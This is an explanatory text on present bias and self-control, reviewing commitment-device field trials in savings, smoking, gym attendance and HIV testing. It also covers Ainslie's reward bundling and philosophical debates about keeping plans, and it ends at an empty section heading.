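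Selective reporting means that researchers are more likely to report an estimate if it shows present bias. Imprecise studies should miss the true value in both directions, so if the imprecise estimates in papers are mostly low, some of the high ones have probably gone unreported. Cheung and colleagues found this pattern for money, both in their first analysis and when they looked only at published papers. They didn't find it for other rewards, but they had just 13 estimates to examine. Imai and colleagues found modest selective reporting in the same direction, and correcting for it reduced the gap between money and other rewards.

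In the 2021 analysis by Cheung and colleagues, present bias was stronger among adults in general than among university students. They suggest that people who turn up to a laboratory on time may have better self-control than most. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no clear difference.

The contrast between money and other rewards holds on average, but some groups don't show it. Cheung, Tymula and Wang followed 697 high school students from low-income families in China and found strong present bias for both money and food. Students with a stronger bias for one tended to have a stronger bias for the other. Perhaps teenagers with little money spend it as soon as they get it, in which case money would work much like food.

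Both meta-analyses include estimates from choices made at one sitting, so a pooled β below 1 doesn't show how often people abandon a plan.

### Changed preferences or new information

Even when people abandon a plan, they may have learned something since making it. In a 1984 study, many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds during labour, and researchers have often cited this as an example of hyperbolic discounting. Read and colleagues point out that almost all of those who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may not have known how painful labour would be. In their own experiment with gift certificates, one woman switched to the sooner certificate because she had just given notice at her job and was short of money, and another because she had remembered her husband's birthday.

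Strack and Taubinsky (2026) argue that the same pattern of revised choices can fit several different assumptions about what people learned between the two dates. Even if such news might be expected to push people in both directions equally, a strong lean towards the sooner reward doesn't establish present bias, because choices show which option a person prefers but not by how much.

Suppose a student has to do a batch of tasks either this Wednesday or next Wednesday. Next week has an 80 percent chance of being slightly more convenient, by 1 unit, and a 20 percent chance of being full of exams and worse by 10 units. In advance, choosing this Wednesday gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average, so the student chooses it. By the time Wednesday comes, the student knows what next week will be like. In four cases out of five it will be more convenient, and the student puts the work off. Of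 100 such students, each with their own timetable, about 80 will postpone the work and none will bring it forward. None of them is present-biased, but an experimenter could easily conclude that they are.

Strack and Taubinsky note that researchers can separate present bias from new information by measuring how strongly people prefer an option, for example in money, instead of only recording which one they choose. If each unit in the example is worth £1, a student would pay up to £1.20 in advance to do the work this Wednesday instead of next. On the day, 80 students would pay £1 to put it off and 20 would pay £10 to avoid putting it off, so the average is still £1.20 in favour of working now. New information spreads the valuations out without changing their average, as long as people's expectations were right and the news doesn't change what money is worth to them. Present bias would lower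 the average.

The experiments with wages come closer to this test than those with only two options, because they record how much work people will do at each rate of pay. The three-day experiment has the further advantage that, on each of the first two days, people chose for that day and for a later one at the same sitting, with the same information. They favoured whichever day was still in the future, even though the second day had also been in the future when they first considered it. News alone could explain this only if people kept finding the current day worse than they had expected.

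Some people may expect to be less busy later. Zauberman and Lynch found that students expected to have more spare money in a month, and reported the same optimism about free time. Someone who always expects to be less busy later will put work off and wrongly predict their own choices, much as a naive present-biased person does. Asking for amounts doesn't remove this problem, because the person's expectations are wrong. But in the three-day experiment, people discounted little, if at all, between one future day and the next. Optimism would produce the same choices only if people expected to be less busy tomorrow than today, but no less busy the day after than tomorrow.

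## Commitment devices in the field: who takes them, what they change and whom they harm

People who join a gym have to predict how often they will go, and a wrong prediction costs them money. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier analysed three years of billing and attendance records for 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, a member could pay $70 to $85 a month, buy a year's membership for ten times the monthly fee, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. At $80 a month, the monthly contract is cheaper than the pass only for someone who goes more than eight times a month.

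Monthly members without an employer's subsidy went to the gym 4.4 times a month in their first six months, paying about $17 a visit. Four out of five would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Among those who joined near the start of the records, the average member spent $1,423 over the whole membership, $614 more than the passes would have cost.

Someone might choose a flat fee as a deliberate commitment, because it makes each further visit free and they expect to use a $10 charge as an excuse to stay at home. But anyone with that much foresight should also predict their attendance correctly. In a small survey at a Californian shopping mall, health-club members expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice the average in the New England records. At 9.5 visits, an $80 fee comes to $8.42 a visit, so the monthly contract would have been the right choice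 if the forecast had been right. When asked to suppose they would go only five times a month, 30 of the 48 respondents preferred the pass.

Monthly members were also slow to cancel, letting an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract. This cost them an average of $187, although they could cancel just by sending a letter or telling staff at the desk. Annual contracts expired unless renewed, whereas monthly contracts continued until cancelled. As a result, monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, even though they had paid extra for the freedom to leave. Forgetfulness or pressure from sales staff could explain the late cancellations, but not the forecasts. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control, or how easily they will fit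 exercise into their lives.

### Kinds of device

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, define a commitment contract as one that removes options or imposes penalties without offering any financial gain. Someone with time-consistent preferences has no reason to sign one. A flat-fee gym membership doesn't qualify, because it saves money for anyone who goes often enough.

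Devices that do qualify differ in what happens when the person gives in:

- Some remove the tempting option. In his 2018 lecture, Laibson listed software that blocks websites, deleting a distracting app, and perhaps buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon.
- Some attach a penalty. On the website stickK, people sign contracts to pay money if they miss a goal they have set themselves.
- Some set a deadline, usually with a penalty for missing it. Laibson's example is a promise to pay each of three people $1,000 if a draft isn't finished by 11:59 on Friday night.
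- Some lock savings away until a chosen date, or until the balance reaches a chosen amount.

A device that removes the tempting option prevents the person from giving in. A financial penalty only makes giving in more expensive, so if it is too small, the person gives in anyway and loses the money. Locked savings have a similar weakness, because the lock stops withdrawals but doesn't make anyone deposit.

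### Trials of savings, smoking and work

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin ran the best-known trial of locked savings, with a bank in the Philippines. They offered existing clients an account that barred withdrawals until a date or savings target the client had chosen. Of those offered the account, 28 percent opened one, and savings rose by 81 percent on average. But *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) points out that half of the people who opened an account made no deposit after the first. Of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within a year. A minority of savers therefore accounts for most of the average gain.

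The trial gave only weak evidence that present bias caused the demand for the account. Women who showed present bias in choices about money were more likely to open one. Ashraf and her co-authors found no such link among men, or among women when the choices were about rice or ice cream.

In another trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 percent signed up, and 66 percent of those failed the test, losing an average of 277 pesos. Even so, the offer raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points. About 4 of every 100 smokers who received the offer signed up and passed the test. If the offer had no effect on those who turned it down, about three of those four would not have quit without it.

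Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan tested a contract for data-entry workers that imposed a large penalty for output below a target and paid nothing extra for high output. The researchers set the penalty, and the workers chose their own targets. The contracts increased effort, and workers set cautious targets and usually met them. As Carrera and colleagues note, signs of time inconsistency predicted who would take the contract, but only after workers had faced the choice repeatedly. Some of the first decisions were probably mistakes, which the workers could correct because the offer was repeated, whereas a smoker with a single six-month contract has no later offer in which to correct a mistake.

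John compared how often people in other trials took a device and then did what they had committed to do. The table gives some of the results.

| Device | Share who took it | Share of takers who followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28% | 50% made a deposit after the first | Savings stay locked |
| Promise to save a future tax refund | 37% | 43% | $75 |
| Savings staked on a nicotine test | 11% | 34% | The savings |
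| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% made at least one visit | 90 to 135 rupees |
| Pay that depends on passing an alcohol test | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 63% | 30 to 60 rupees a day |
| Commercial bet on losing weight | Not known | 20% | $143 on average |

John warns against using these shares to measure who benefited, because someone who tries to quit smoking and fails the test may still have gained from trying. The comparison does show how often people pay the penalty. A sophisticated person would choose a penalty large enough to work and would pay it only when something unexpected made the plan a bad one.

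People may also want restrictions for reasons unrelated to self-control. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, reviewed 21 savings products in seven countries in *Commitments to Save* (2021). For every product, more than 20 percent of people opened an account, and 87 percent did in a Kenyan trial where opening was free but withdrawals carried high fees. Those clients were small traders without bank accounts, so many may have wanted a safe place for their money. A locked account also gives people an excuse when relatives ask for money. Demand for a lock is therefore weaker evidence of present bias than demand for a penalty, because relatives have no reason to care about a penalty.

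One choice in the review is hard to explain in either way. Just before the harvest, researchers asked Kenyan farmers when an aid worker should return to offer them fertiliser at the normal price. The farmers could choose any time, and 44 percent asked for a visit immediately after the harvest, when they would have the most cash. They seem to have expected that otherwise they would put off buying fertiliser until the money was gone.

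### Why markets sell so few commitments

If many people know that they give in to temptation, firms should be able to make money by selling them restrictions. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that firms hardly ever do this without the help of behavioural economists or their students. Two of the three founders of stickK, for example, were the researchers Ian Ayres and Dean Karlan. Even in experiments, people rarely pay much to restrict themselves. In the Berkeley experiment on transcription and Tetris, commitment was popular only when it was free. In the alcohol trial, however, a third of the participants accepted the test-dependent pay even when it cost them money.

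Naivety is one possible reason people refuse commitment devices, but Laibson doubts that many people are completely naive, and his model shows that even a sophisticated person may have good reason to refuse one.

In the model, a person has one task to do, such as enrolling in a workplace pension. Each day of delay costs $5. The effort of doing the task also has a dollar cost, which varies with how busy the person is and which they learn each morning. In Laibson's main example, this cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. The person has a β of 0.7 and discounts all future days equally. Before the first day, they can either commit to doing the task that day or remain free to choose when to do it.

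The expected cost with a binding date is $20, because the person has to do the task that day, however busy it turns out to be.

1. On any morning the person compares the effort that day, which has full weight, with the cost of waiting, which they multiply by 0.7. They act if the effort is below some threshold c.
2. Since c lies between 0 and 40, the chance of acting on a given day is c/40, and the average effort on the day they act is c/2.
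3. The average number of days they wait is 40/c − 1, at $5 a day. The total expected cost is therefore c/2 + 5(40/c − 1).
4. At the threshold, acting and waiting seem equally good. Waiting costs another $5 plus the total in step 3, so c = 0.7 × (c/2 + 200/c), which gives a threshold of about $14.70.

The person therefore waits for a day when the effort costs less than $14.70. On average they wait 1.7 days, which costs $8.60, and then spend $7.30 on effort, for a total of about $16. That is $4 less than with the binding date.

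The person procrastinates. Without present bias, they would act on any day when the effort cost less than $20, and their expected total cost would be $15. Procrastination adds only about $1 to that, while a binding date adds $5 because it applies however busy they are that day. A sophisticated person therefore chooses not to commit to a date.

The result changes if the cost of the effort varies little from day to day. Suppose it is always between $16 and $24, again with an average of $20. There is now little to gain by waiting for an easy day, but the biased person still waits. The table shows the expected cost in both cases. The last column gives the cost of staying free predicted by a partially naive person, who has a β of 0.7 but believes it is 0.85.

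| Effort on any day | Binding date | Free, without present bias | Free, with β = 0.7 | Free, as a partially naive person predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | $20.00 | $15.00 | $15.97 | $15.23 |
| $16 to $24 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $23.34 | $20.74 |

When the effort is predictable, a sophisticated person would pay up to $3.34 for the binding date, but a partially naive person would pay only 74 cents. Neither would pay the $5 that Laibson roughly estimates it costs to set up such a contract, including the trouble. Free commitments could still attract people, which fits the trials, where researchers usually charge nothing.

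A contract that excused the person on busy days would solve the problem, but nobody else can tell how busy they are, so anyone who wanted to put the task off could claim to be busy. Laibson's calculation covers a single kind of task and depends on the numbers he chose. He says other realistic settings might favour commitment more. People with an addiction, for instance, may lose far more than a dollar by giving in.

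Some restrictions may survive in markets even if no one seeks them out as commitments. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that people join organisations whose existing members do well. If members do well because the organisation limits their choices, even naive people will end up accepting the limits.

### Penalties that were too small

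Laibson's model explains why people might refuse a commitment. John studied people who accepted one, and found that most of them lost money.

The trial involved 913 people from low-income areas near two branches of a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Everyone received a free savings account containing 100 pesos, then worth $2.40, and drew up a plan to save for a coming expense such as school fees or house repairs. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could then sign a contract that made the plan binding. Those who signed had to deposit a fixed amount every week or two or pay a penalty they had chosen, which the bank presented as a donation to charity. A quarter could instead choose the locked account from Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's trial, and the rest received no further offer.

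Twenty-seven percent of those offered the instalment contract signed it. By each person's planned goal date, an average of 130 days later, the offer had raised bank savings by 429 pesos per person, after penalties and counting those who refused. This was about a fifth of the median household's weekly income and almost three times the effect of offering the locked account.

Yet 55 percent of those who signed defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of them defaulted immediately after opening the account, so few of these people had saved anything extra. Only about one in eight of those offered the contract signed it and completed the plan, and they must account for most of the average gain.

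The locked account also did little for most of the people who opened one. Of those offered it, 42 percent accepted, but 79 percent of those who accepted made no deposit after the opening balance. Those who had chosen a target amount could not withdraw even that balance until they had saved the rest. If they gave up, the money stayed in the account until the bank's dormancy fees used it up.

John suggests that the people who defaulted on the instalment contract had some idea of their present bias but underestimated it, and so chose penalties that were too small. Suppose a deposit lowers someone's satisfaction by 10 units when they make it and raises it by 15 later, and their β is 0.5. When the deposit is due, they value the later benefit at only 7.5, so only a penalty above 2.5 will get them to deposit. But if they believe their β is 0.6, they expect to value the benefit at 9 and think any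 penalty above 1 will be enough. They choose a penalty of 1.5, then default because depositing seems to leave them 2.5 worse off and defaulting only 1.5.

A fully sophisticated person would choose a penalty of 3 and never pay it, and a completely naive person would not sign. Only a partially naive person pays for a device that doesn't work. Even a slight underestimate of one's own present bias is enough to make the device fail if people choose the smallest penalty they expect to work. A very large penalty could prevent this, but it would be dangerous for someone who might fall ill or lose a week's income.

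Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the defaults. If illness or lost income had been the main cause, people would have stopped at various points in their plans, but most either stopped at once or completed them. Differences between people also fit the explanation. John combined a test of time inconsistency with a question about temptation to measure how well people understood their bias. Among people with similar inconsistency, those who understood it better were less likely to sign, but those who did sign chose larger penalties and defaulted less often.

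This evidence is only a correlation and relies on a new measure. John also considers over-optimism about income, conflict within households and persuasion by the bank's marketers. Still, clients' responses to a later offer of a second round supported the idea that many had taken the first contract by mistake.

### Contracts to go to the gym less

Carrera and colleagues tested more directly whether people take commitment contracts by mistake. They recruited 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest and offered them a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8 times in the next four weeks. They made the same offer for 12 and 16 visits. The conditional payment is never larger than the certain one, so the only reason to choose it is to put pressure on oneself to go.

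Demand was high, with 64 percent choosing the contract for 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit payment made 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. Without the rest of the trial, these results would look like strong evidence that people know their weakness and benefit from commitment.

But the researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, depending on the number of visits. About half the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Someone might want help to exercise less, but the same person can hardly want help to exercise both more and less.

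Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand to errors in valuing the contracts and a general tendency to accept unfamiliar offers. Random errors inflate measured demand when few people have a real reason to sign. If true demand were zero, some people would still sign by mistake, and no errors in the other direction could offset them. People prone to such errors will tend to accept both kinds of contract, which would explain why those who accepted one kind were more likely to accept the other. The researchers ruled out two other explanations, that participants had confused "fewer" with "more" and that they had not taken the questions seriously.

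The trial separately measured how much people wanted to change their behaviour. Suppose a member expects to make 8 visits in the four weeks, and the researchers offer an extra $1 for each visit. If the payment doesn't affect how often the member goes, it is worth $8. A member who will pay more than about $8 for this incentive must also value being made to go more often. On average, members valued each extra visit that an incentive would produce at $1.78, so they had some awareness of a self-control problem. But those who valued the change most were hardly more likely than others to take the commitment contracts.

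The researchers then tried to make members more aware of their bias. An early version only showed members their past attendance, which did little to change their forecasts. Later participants also learned that members of this gym tended to overestimate their attendance. This lowered forecasts and made people more willing to pay for incentives, but it reduced demand for contracts to go more. This makes sense if people underestimate their bias. Someone who expects to go 13 times sees little risk in staking $80 on 12 visits. With a more realistic forecast, the same person may expect to lose the money.

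The researchers estimated a β of 0.55 and a believed β of 0.84 from the forecasts, choices and attendance records. People therefore recognised only part of their bias, unlike the participants in two of the work experiments, who seemed unaware that they had any. The information lowered the believed β from 0.86 to 0.78.

By these estimates, the contracts harmed the average person who took them, judged by people's long-run preferences. The average loss was equivalent to $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16. Society gained slightly, because someone else keeps the money that members forfeit. But paying everyone a small amount for each visit would have produced much larger gains for the same increase in attendance.

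A payment per visit avoids some of the problems with a fixed target. Someone who falls ill for a week loses only the payments for the visits they miss, while someone with a 12-visit contract may lose the whole $80. Once they can no longer reach 12, they have no further incentive to go. But somebody else has to fund the payments, so this is a policy for an employer or a government, not a device that people can easily arrange for themselves.

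The researchers acknowledge that their welfare figures depend on the β-δ model and on a four-week trial in one gym. Their finding about contracts in opposite directions doesn't depend on the model and raises doubts about earlier trials. Only 17 of the 33 studies of commitment contracts they reviewed mentioned that confusion, pressure to please the experimenter or similar influences might have affected demand.

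### Devices with no penalty

If people lose money because they choose penalties badly, one solution is a device with no penalty. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, compared devices with and without a penalty in Malawi, where most clinics see patients without appointments. They recruited 1,232 men at bars and nightclubs in the city of Zomba and encouraged them to have a free HIV test. Every man received phone credit for taking part, and a voucher for a little more if he visited a clinic.

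The researchers told the men that they could stake half of the phone credit, worth $1.38 or about half a day's income, on going to a clinic. They asked each man whether he wanted to make the stake, and only then revealed his randomly assigned group. One group received nothing further, and a second could make the stake. A third could book an appointment at a clinic and time of their choice, with a reminder call two days before, and a fourth could do both. Nobody paid anything for missing an appointment. The table shows the results over the study's three months.

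| Offer | Share who accepted | Increase in testing, compared with no offer |
|---|---|---|
| Staked money | About 50% | 8 percentage points |
| Appointment | 65% | 16 percentage points |
| Both | Not comparable | 18 percentage points |

In the group with neither offer, 11 percent of the men had a test, so appointments more than doubled the rate. Staking money also increased testing on average, but Derksen and colleagues found that 64 percent of the men who made a stake without an appointment lost it. That is almost exactly the average loss rate across earlier health studies in which people staked their own money. Some men collected the money without having a test, because they only had to visit the clinic to get it.

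The researchers had asked every man about the stake, so they could identify those who wanted one but didn't get it. Among these men, an appointment alone raised testing by nearly 20 percentage points, more than twice its effect on men who hadn't wanted a stake. Adding the stake made little further difference. This suggests that appointments work partly as a commitment, and that men who wanted help with self-control could get most of it without risking money.

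Patients still have a social reason to keep an appointment, because missing it wastes the staff's time. The reminder call probably also helped, since men with appointments came for tests weeks after testing in the other groups had almost stopped. Some came on a different day from the one they had booked, which suggests that they had forgotten and the call reminded them. But about seven in ten of the men tested after the call came on the day of their appointment, and a reminder alone would have spread the visits over more days. The trial had no group that received only a reminder, so it can't show how much of the effect came from remembering and how much from feeling obliged to go.

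Devices without penalties also did well in some of the savings trials that J-PAL reviewed. In Kenya, researchers gave members of savings groups a metal box in which to save for health expenses. Some members kept the key, and an aid worker held it for others. Among those who kept the key, 74 percent used the box, compared with 65 percent of those given the stricter version, whose key the aid worker held. The stricter box protected the money from temptation but made it unavailable in an emergency, which is the loss of flexibility in Laibson's model. Even so, about 12 percent of those offered the stricter box later asked for the aid worker to keep holding the key. In Uganda, schoolchildren saved more when they knew they would receive their savings in cash at the end of term than when they would receive vouchers for school materials.

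A soft device has the opposite weakness, because the person can ignore it. In John's trial, the instalment contract raised savings more than the locked account, probably because it penalised missed deposits, but those penalties also cost most of its users money. An optional penalty protects people who recognise that it won't work for them, but not those who misjudge how large it needs to be. Workers in the trial by Kaur and her co-authors did better with a large penalty set by the researchers, cautious targets they chose themselves and repeated chances to reconsider.

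An appointment won't help someone who doesn't want to do the thing it is for. In a study of people who were strongly reluctant to have a COVID vaccine, appointments had no effect on vaccination. In Malawi, by contrast, 94 percent of the men said at the start that they were willing to be tested later, but only 11 percent of those left to themselves went.

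## Keeping a plan without an outside device

A person who foresees a reversal but has no lock, penalty or appointment can still try to keep the plan by willpower. Ainslie uses the same hyperbolic curve that causes the reversal to explain how this could work. In his account, the person treats today's choice as a test case for similar future choices. Someone trying to give up smoking may think that if they have a cigarette today, they will probably have one tomorrow and next week. One lapse then puts the benefits of a long series of choices at stake. Ainslie calls this kind of resolution a personal rule.

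### Adding up a series of choices

Suppose the choice between 6 now and 10 a day later comes up every five days, and the person's discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t). The table shows what the rewards in the first five choices are worth to the person today.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 | Advantage of waiting | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
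| 5 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.43 | −0.57 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.29 | −0.28 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.17 | +0.10 |

In today's choice alone, the 6 is worth 1.00 more than the 10 after discounting. Waiting is worth more in every later choice, but it takes four of those to outweigh the first. A person who had to choose the same way every time would therefore take the 6 in a series of four choices and wait for the 10 in a series of five.

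When a person decides a series of choices together, the advantage of waiting shrinks only slowly for choices further in the future, because a hyperbola is nearly flat at long delays. In an endless series, the sum of these advantages would grow without limit, so waiting would win whenever the later reward was larger at all. A quasi-hyperbolic chooser with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, choosing between a small immediate reward of 6 and a later one of 10, needs to combine only two choices to prefer waiting, because the two small rewards are worth 6 + 3 = 9 and the two large ones 5 + 5 = 10.

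Bundling can't change an exponential chooser's decision. Five days of delay multiply the value of both rewards by γ^5, so each later choice is a scaled-down copy of today's. Over the whole series, the advantage of taking the 6 is

(6 − 10γ) × (1 + γ^5 + γ^10 + …).

The second bracket is always positive, so the answer depends only on whether 6 is more than 10γ, as it does for a single choice. With γ = 0.5, the 6 is ahead by 1.00 in today's choice and by 0.03 in the choice five days away, and each further choice adds to its lead.

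### Why the next self should care

The calculation assumes that the person either always takes the 6 or always waits. Without a device, they can also take the 6 today and start waiting next time. Over the five choices, this option is worth 9.30 today, compared with 8.30 for always waiting and 8.21 for never waiting. In an open-ended series, it will look best again in five days, so a person who keeps believing that they will wait next time will take the 6 every time.

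A personal rule therefore works only if the person doubts that they can give in now and behave differently later. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma against the person's future states of mind. Each self would like to take the 6 and have later selves wait. But if today's self gives in, the next one will expect further lapses, see nothing left to protect and give in too, whereas waiting today gives the next self some reason to expect that waiting will continue.

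The series also has to be open-ended. If it has exactly five choices, only four remain when the second one comes, and taking the 6 is then worth 0.07 more than waiting. A person who foresees this has no reason to wait the first time either.

### Experiments with bundled choices

In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) tested whether the values of repeated rewards add up in this way for rats. Eight rats could press one lever for immediate sugar water or another for 150 microlitres after three seconds. The immediate amount varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. In the bundled sessions, one press produced the chosen delay and reward three times in a row, in six-second cycles. Bundling made the rats choose the delayed reward more often when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres. At other amounts, they overwhelmingly preferred one lever whether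 or not the rewards were bundled. The effect appeared in both halves of the 72-session experiment, although the statistical evidence was weaker in the second half.

The rats didn't need a personal rule, because the apparatus delivered the whole series after one press. To test something closer to willpower, Kirby and Guastello (2001) compared two ways of linking people's choices. In one, a single decision fixed the whole series. In the other, people chose each time, but the researchers suggested to them that their current choice was a good indication of how they would choose later.

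Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2011), in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, made the same comparison with students in Cape Town, who chose four times at two-week intervals and received all the money they chose. The table combines their results with Kirby and Guastello's, as summarised in the systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*.

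| Participants and reward | Effect of the suggestion | Effect when one decision fixed the series |
|---|---|---|
| 72 students, money | No clear change | More waiting |
| 38 students, food | More waiting | Still more waiting |
| 30 smokers, money | Reports differ | More waiting |
| 30 non-smokers, money | No change | No change |

Hofmeyr and colleagues report that smokers waited more after the suggestion, but the review lists no change for them. The 30 smokers were divided among three groups, so a few people could decide the result. The researchers had expected non-smokers to respond less, on the theory that non-smokers already think of their choices as a series. The review also includes a study that did not find the effect. Białaszek and Ostaszewski asked 54 people about hypothetical payments, and bundling made no difference for small sums. For large sums, people discounted a sequence more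 steeply than a single payment.

Many of these experiments also confounded bundling with reward size. Three payments of $1,000 are a larger reward than one, and people discount larger sums less steeply, so this magnitude effect could be mistaken for an effect of bundling. To avoid this, Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, kept the totals the same. They asked 252 adults to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, with each sum arriving either all at once or in three or nine equal instalments.

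On average, people would wait about 266 days for the larger sum when it came all at once. When it came in three instalments, they would wait 443 days before the first and the same time between instalments. With nine instalments, they would wait 715 days each time. A hyperbola that gives 266 days for the single payment predicts about 407 days for three instalments, close to the observed average, but individual responses varied too much to establish a precise match.

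Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, used a similar method with 302 smokers. Bundling made the smokers give more weight to delayed gains and losses, especially losses, but bundles of nine worked no better than bundles of three. The researchers suggest that people trying to quit might benefit from thinking about the accumulated harm of smoking, but knew of no clinical test of this.

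There is therefore fairly good evidence that bundled rewards add up, but much weaker evidence that people can get the same benefit just by regarding their choices as linked. Only the conditions in which experimenters suggested such a link test this, and their results are mixed.

### When a future choice becomes an excuse

Thinking about future choices can make people less patient. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 132 business students 100 rupees immediately or 175 rupees in two weeks. Among those who knew of only one choice, 37 percent took the immediate money, compared with 65 percent of those who knew they would have the same choice again a month later. The difference came from students who scored high on a test of self-control, 21 percent of whom took the immediate money in the first group and 64 percent in the second. The other students mostly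 took the immediate money either way.

In another experiment, Khan and Dhar had 160 women choose between a large cookie and a plain fat-free yogurt, and varied what the women knew about the following week.

| What participants expected next week | Share choosing the cookie today |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% |
| The same choice again | 70% |
| A yogurt, with no choice | 90% |
| A cookie, with no choice | 42.5% |

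Khan and Dhar's explanation is that people feel less guilty about giving in now because they expect to choose well next time. In a related experiment with magazines, 67 percent of people predicted that they would pick a serious one the following week, but only 36 percent of a comparable group did. Discounting alone can't explain the increase in indulgence, because if the person will make the later choices separately, the 6 is ahead by 1.00 today whether or not they think about those choices. Something else, such as guilt, has to change the value of giving in.

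The researchers then told some participants that whatever they chose today, they would probably choose again next week. This cut the share choosing the cookie from 90 to 53 percent. Among people who knew of only one choice, 47 percent chose the cookie, so the suggestion removed the excuse but didn't make people more restrained than that group. Ainslie's theory predicts a share below 47 percent, because the later rewards should now count in favour of the yogurt. The certainty of a cookie next week also made no clear difference in the earlier experiment, and Khan and Dhar suggest that the combined harm of two cookies may have seemed too small to matter there.

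The food results may also be weak evidence about willpower. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers regard choosing a treat over a healthier food as a failure of self-control only if the choice violates a long-term goal and they expect to regret it. This objection doesn't apply to the result with rupees, but choices about money are a poor test of temptation for other reasons. Even so, the experiments show that a personal rule can use future choices to strengthen a person's resolve only if that person expects to repeat today's decision, and a naive person expects to do better.

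### Can it be rational to follow a plan one no longer prefers?

In Ainslie's account, a person who waits is still doing what they most want, once they count the whole series. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that a person can have good reason to carry out a plan even if another option now looks better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this claim.

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational person can be resolute and wait for the later reward of 10 as planned, even though the earlier reward of 6 is now worth more to them. Both think rationality means deliberating in the way that serves a person best overall, and that reopening every plan serves people badly.

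Michael Bratman argues that people use intentions to coordinate what they do over months and years, which would be impossible if they gave an intention no weight once they had formed it. He therefore thinks there is rational pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it. He also thinks a person should consider how they will view their choice when the plan is over. Someone who takes the 6 can expect to regret it, which counts in favour of waiting.

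Bratman's condition also applies to cases without hyperbolic discounting. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device with 1,001 settings, each delivering slightly more electric current than the last. Every week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so one more step always seems worthwhile, but the highest settings are agony. If he had planned to stop at a comfortable setting, then on Bratman's view he should stop there, because following his preference every week leads to a result he will regret.

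In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires that the person expects to have later. Temptation tends to change people's judgement as well as their desires, so someone who reconsiders a resolution while tempted will probably decide that giving in is best. Holton argues that it can be rational not to reconsider. His argument is less help to someone who has already reconsidered and concluded that giving in is best.

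The main objection is that carrying out a plan can be pointless when the time comes to act. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the standard example. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and they keep it whether or not they drink. By the afternoon, they have no reason to drink. If they can foresee this, it is hard to see how they could form the intention at midnight.

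Gauthier and McClennen accept that a person who did well to adopt the plan should drink the toxin, since someone able to do so would be a million dollars richer than someone who always chose the best action at the moment. Many philosophers think that accepting this counts against the theory. Bratman uses regret to distinguish drinking the toxin from waiting for the 10. A person who waits will later be glad of the reward, whereas drinking the toxin brings only a day's illness. In more recent work, Bratman has also moved away from the idea that rational people act against their current preferences, and suggests instead that there may be rational pressure to bring those preferences into line with the plan.

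Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether plans are necessary. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web loses nothing by browsing for one more second, but will never finish if they always reason this way. They only have to stop in time, whether or not they had planned when. This seems right for goals that leave some slack. A person who repeatedly faces a strong temptation may still need a plan to make sure they stop at all.

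Ainslie's account avoids the toxin objection but depends on the person's belief that today's choice affects later ones, which may be false. If a lapse today is only a sign that the person is weak-willed, waiting today won't make them stronger next time. Ainslie answers that a lapse does affect later choices, because it lowers the person's expectation of future self-control, and that expectation gives them a reason to wait. Robert Nozick proposed a version that doesn't require this belief. An extra helping of food can come to symbolise overeating in general, so a person may avoid it for what it stands for, even if eating it would have no effect on later meals.

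Researchers also disagree about whether keeping a resolution takes effort. Ainslie holds that people can resist temptation by resolve without effort, whereas suppressing a desire takes effort. In *Resolve is always effortful*, Massin and Gauchot (2021) reply that resolve always takes effort, and that the apparently effortless cases are habits left over from earlier resolve.

### The costs of personal rules

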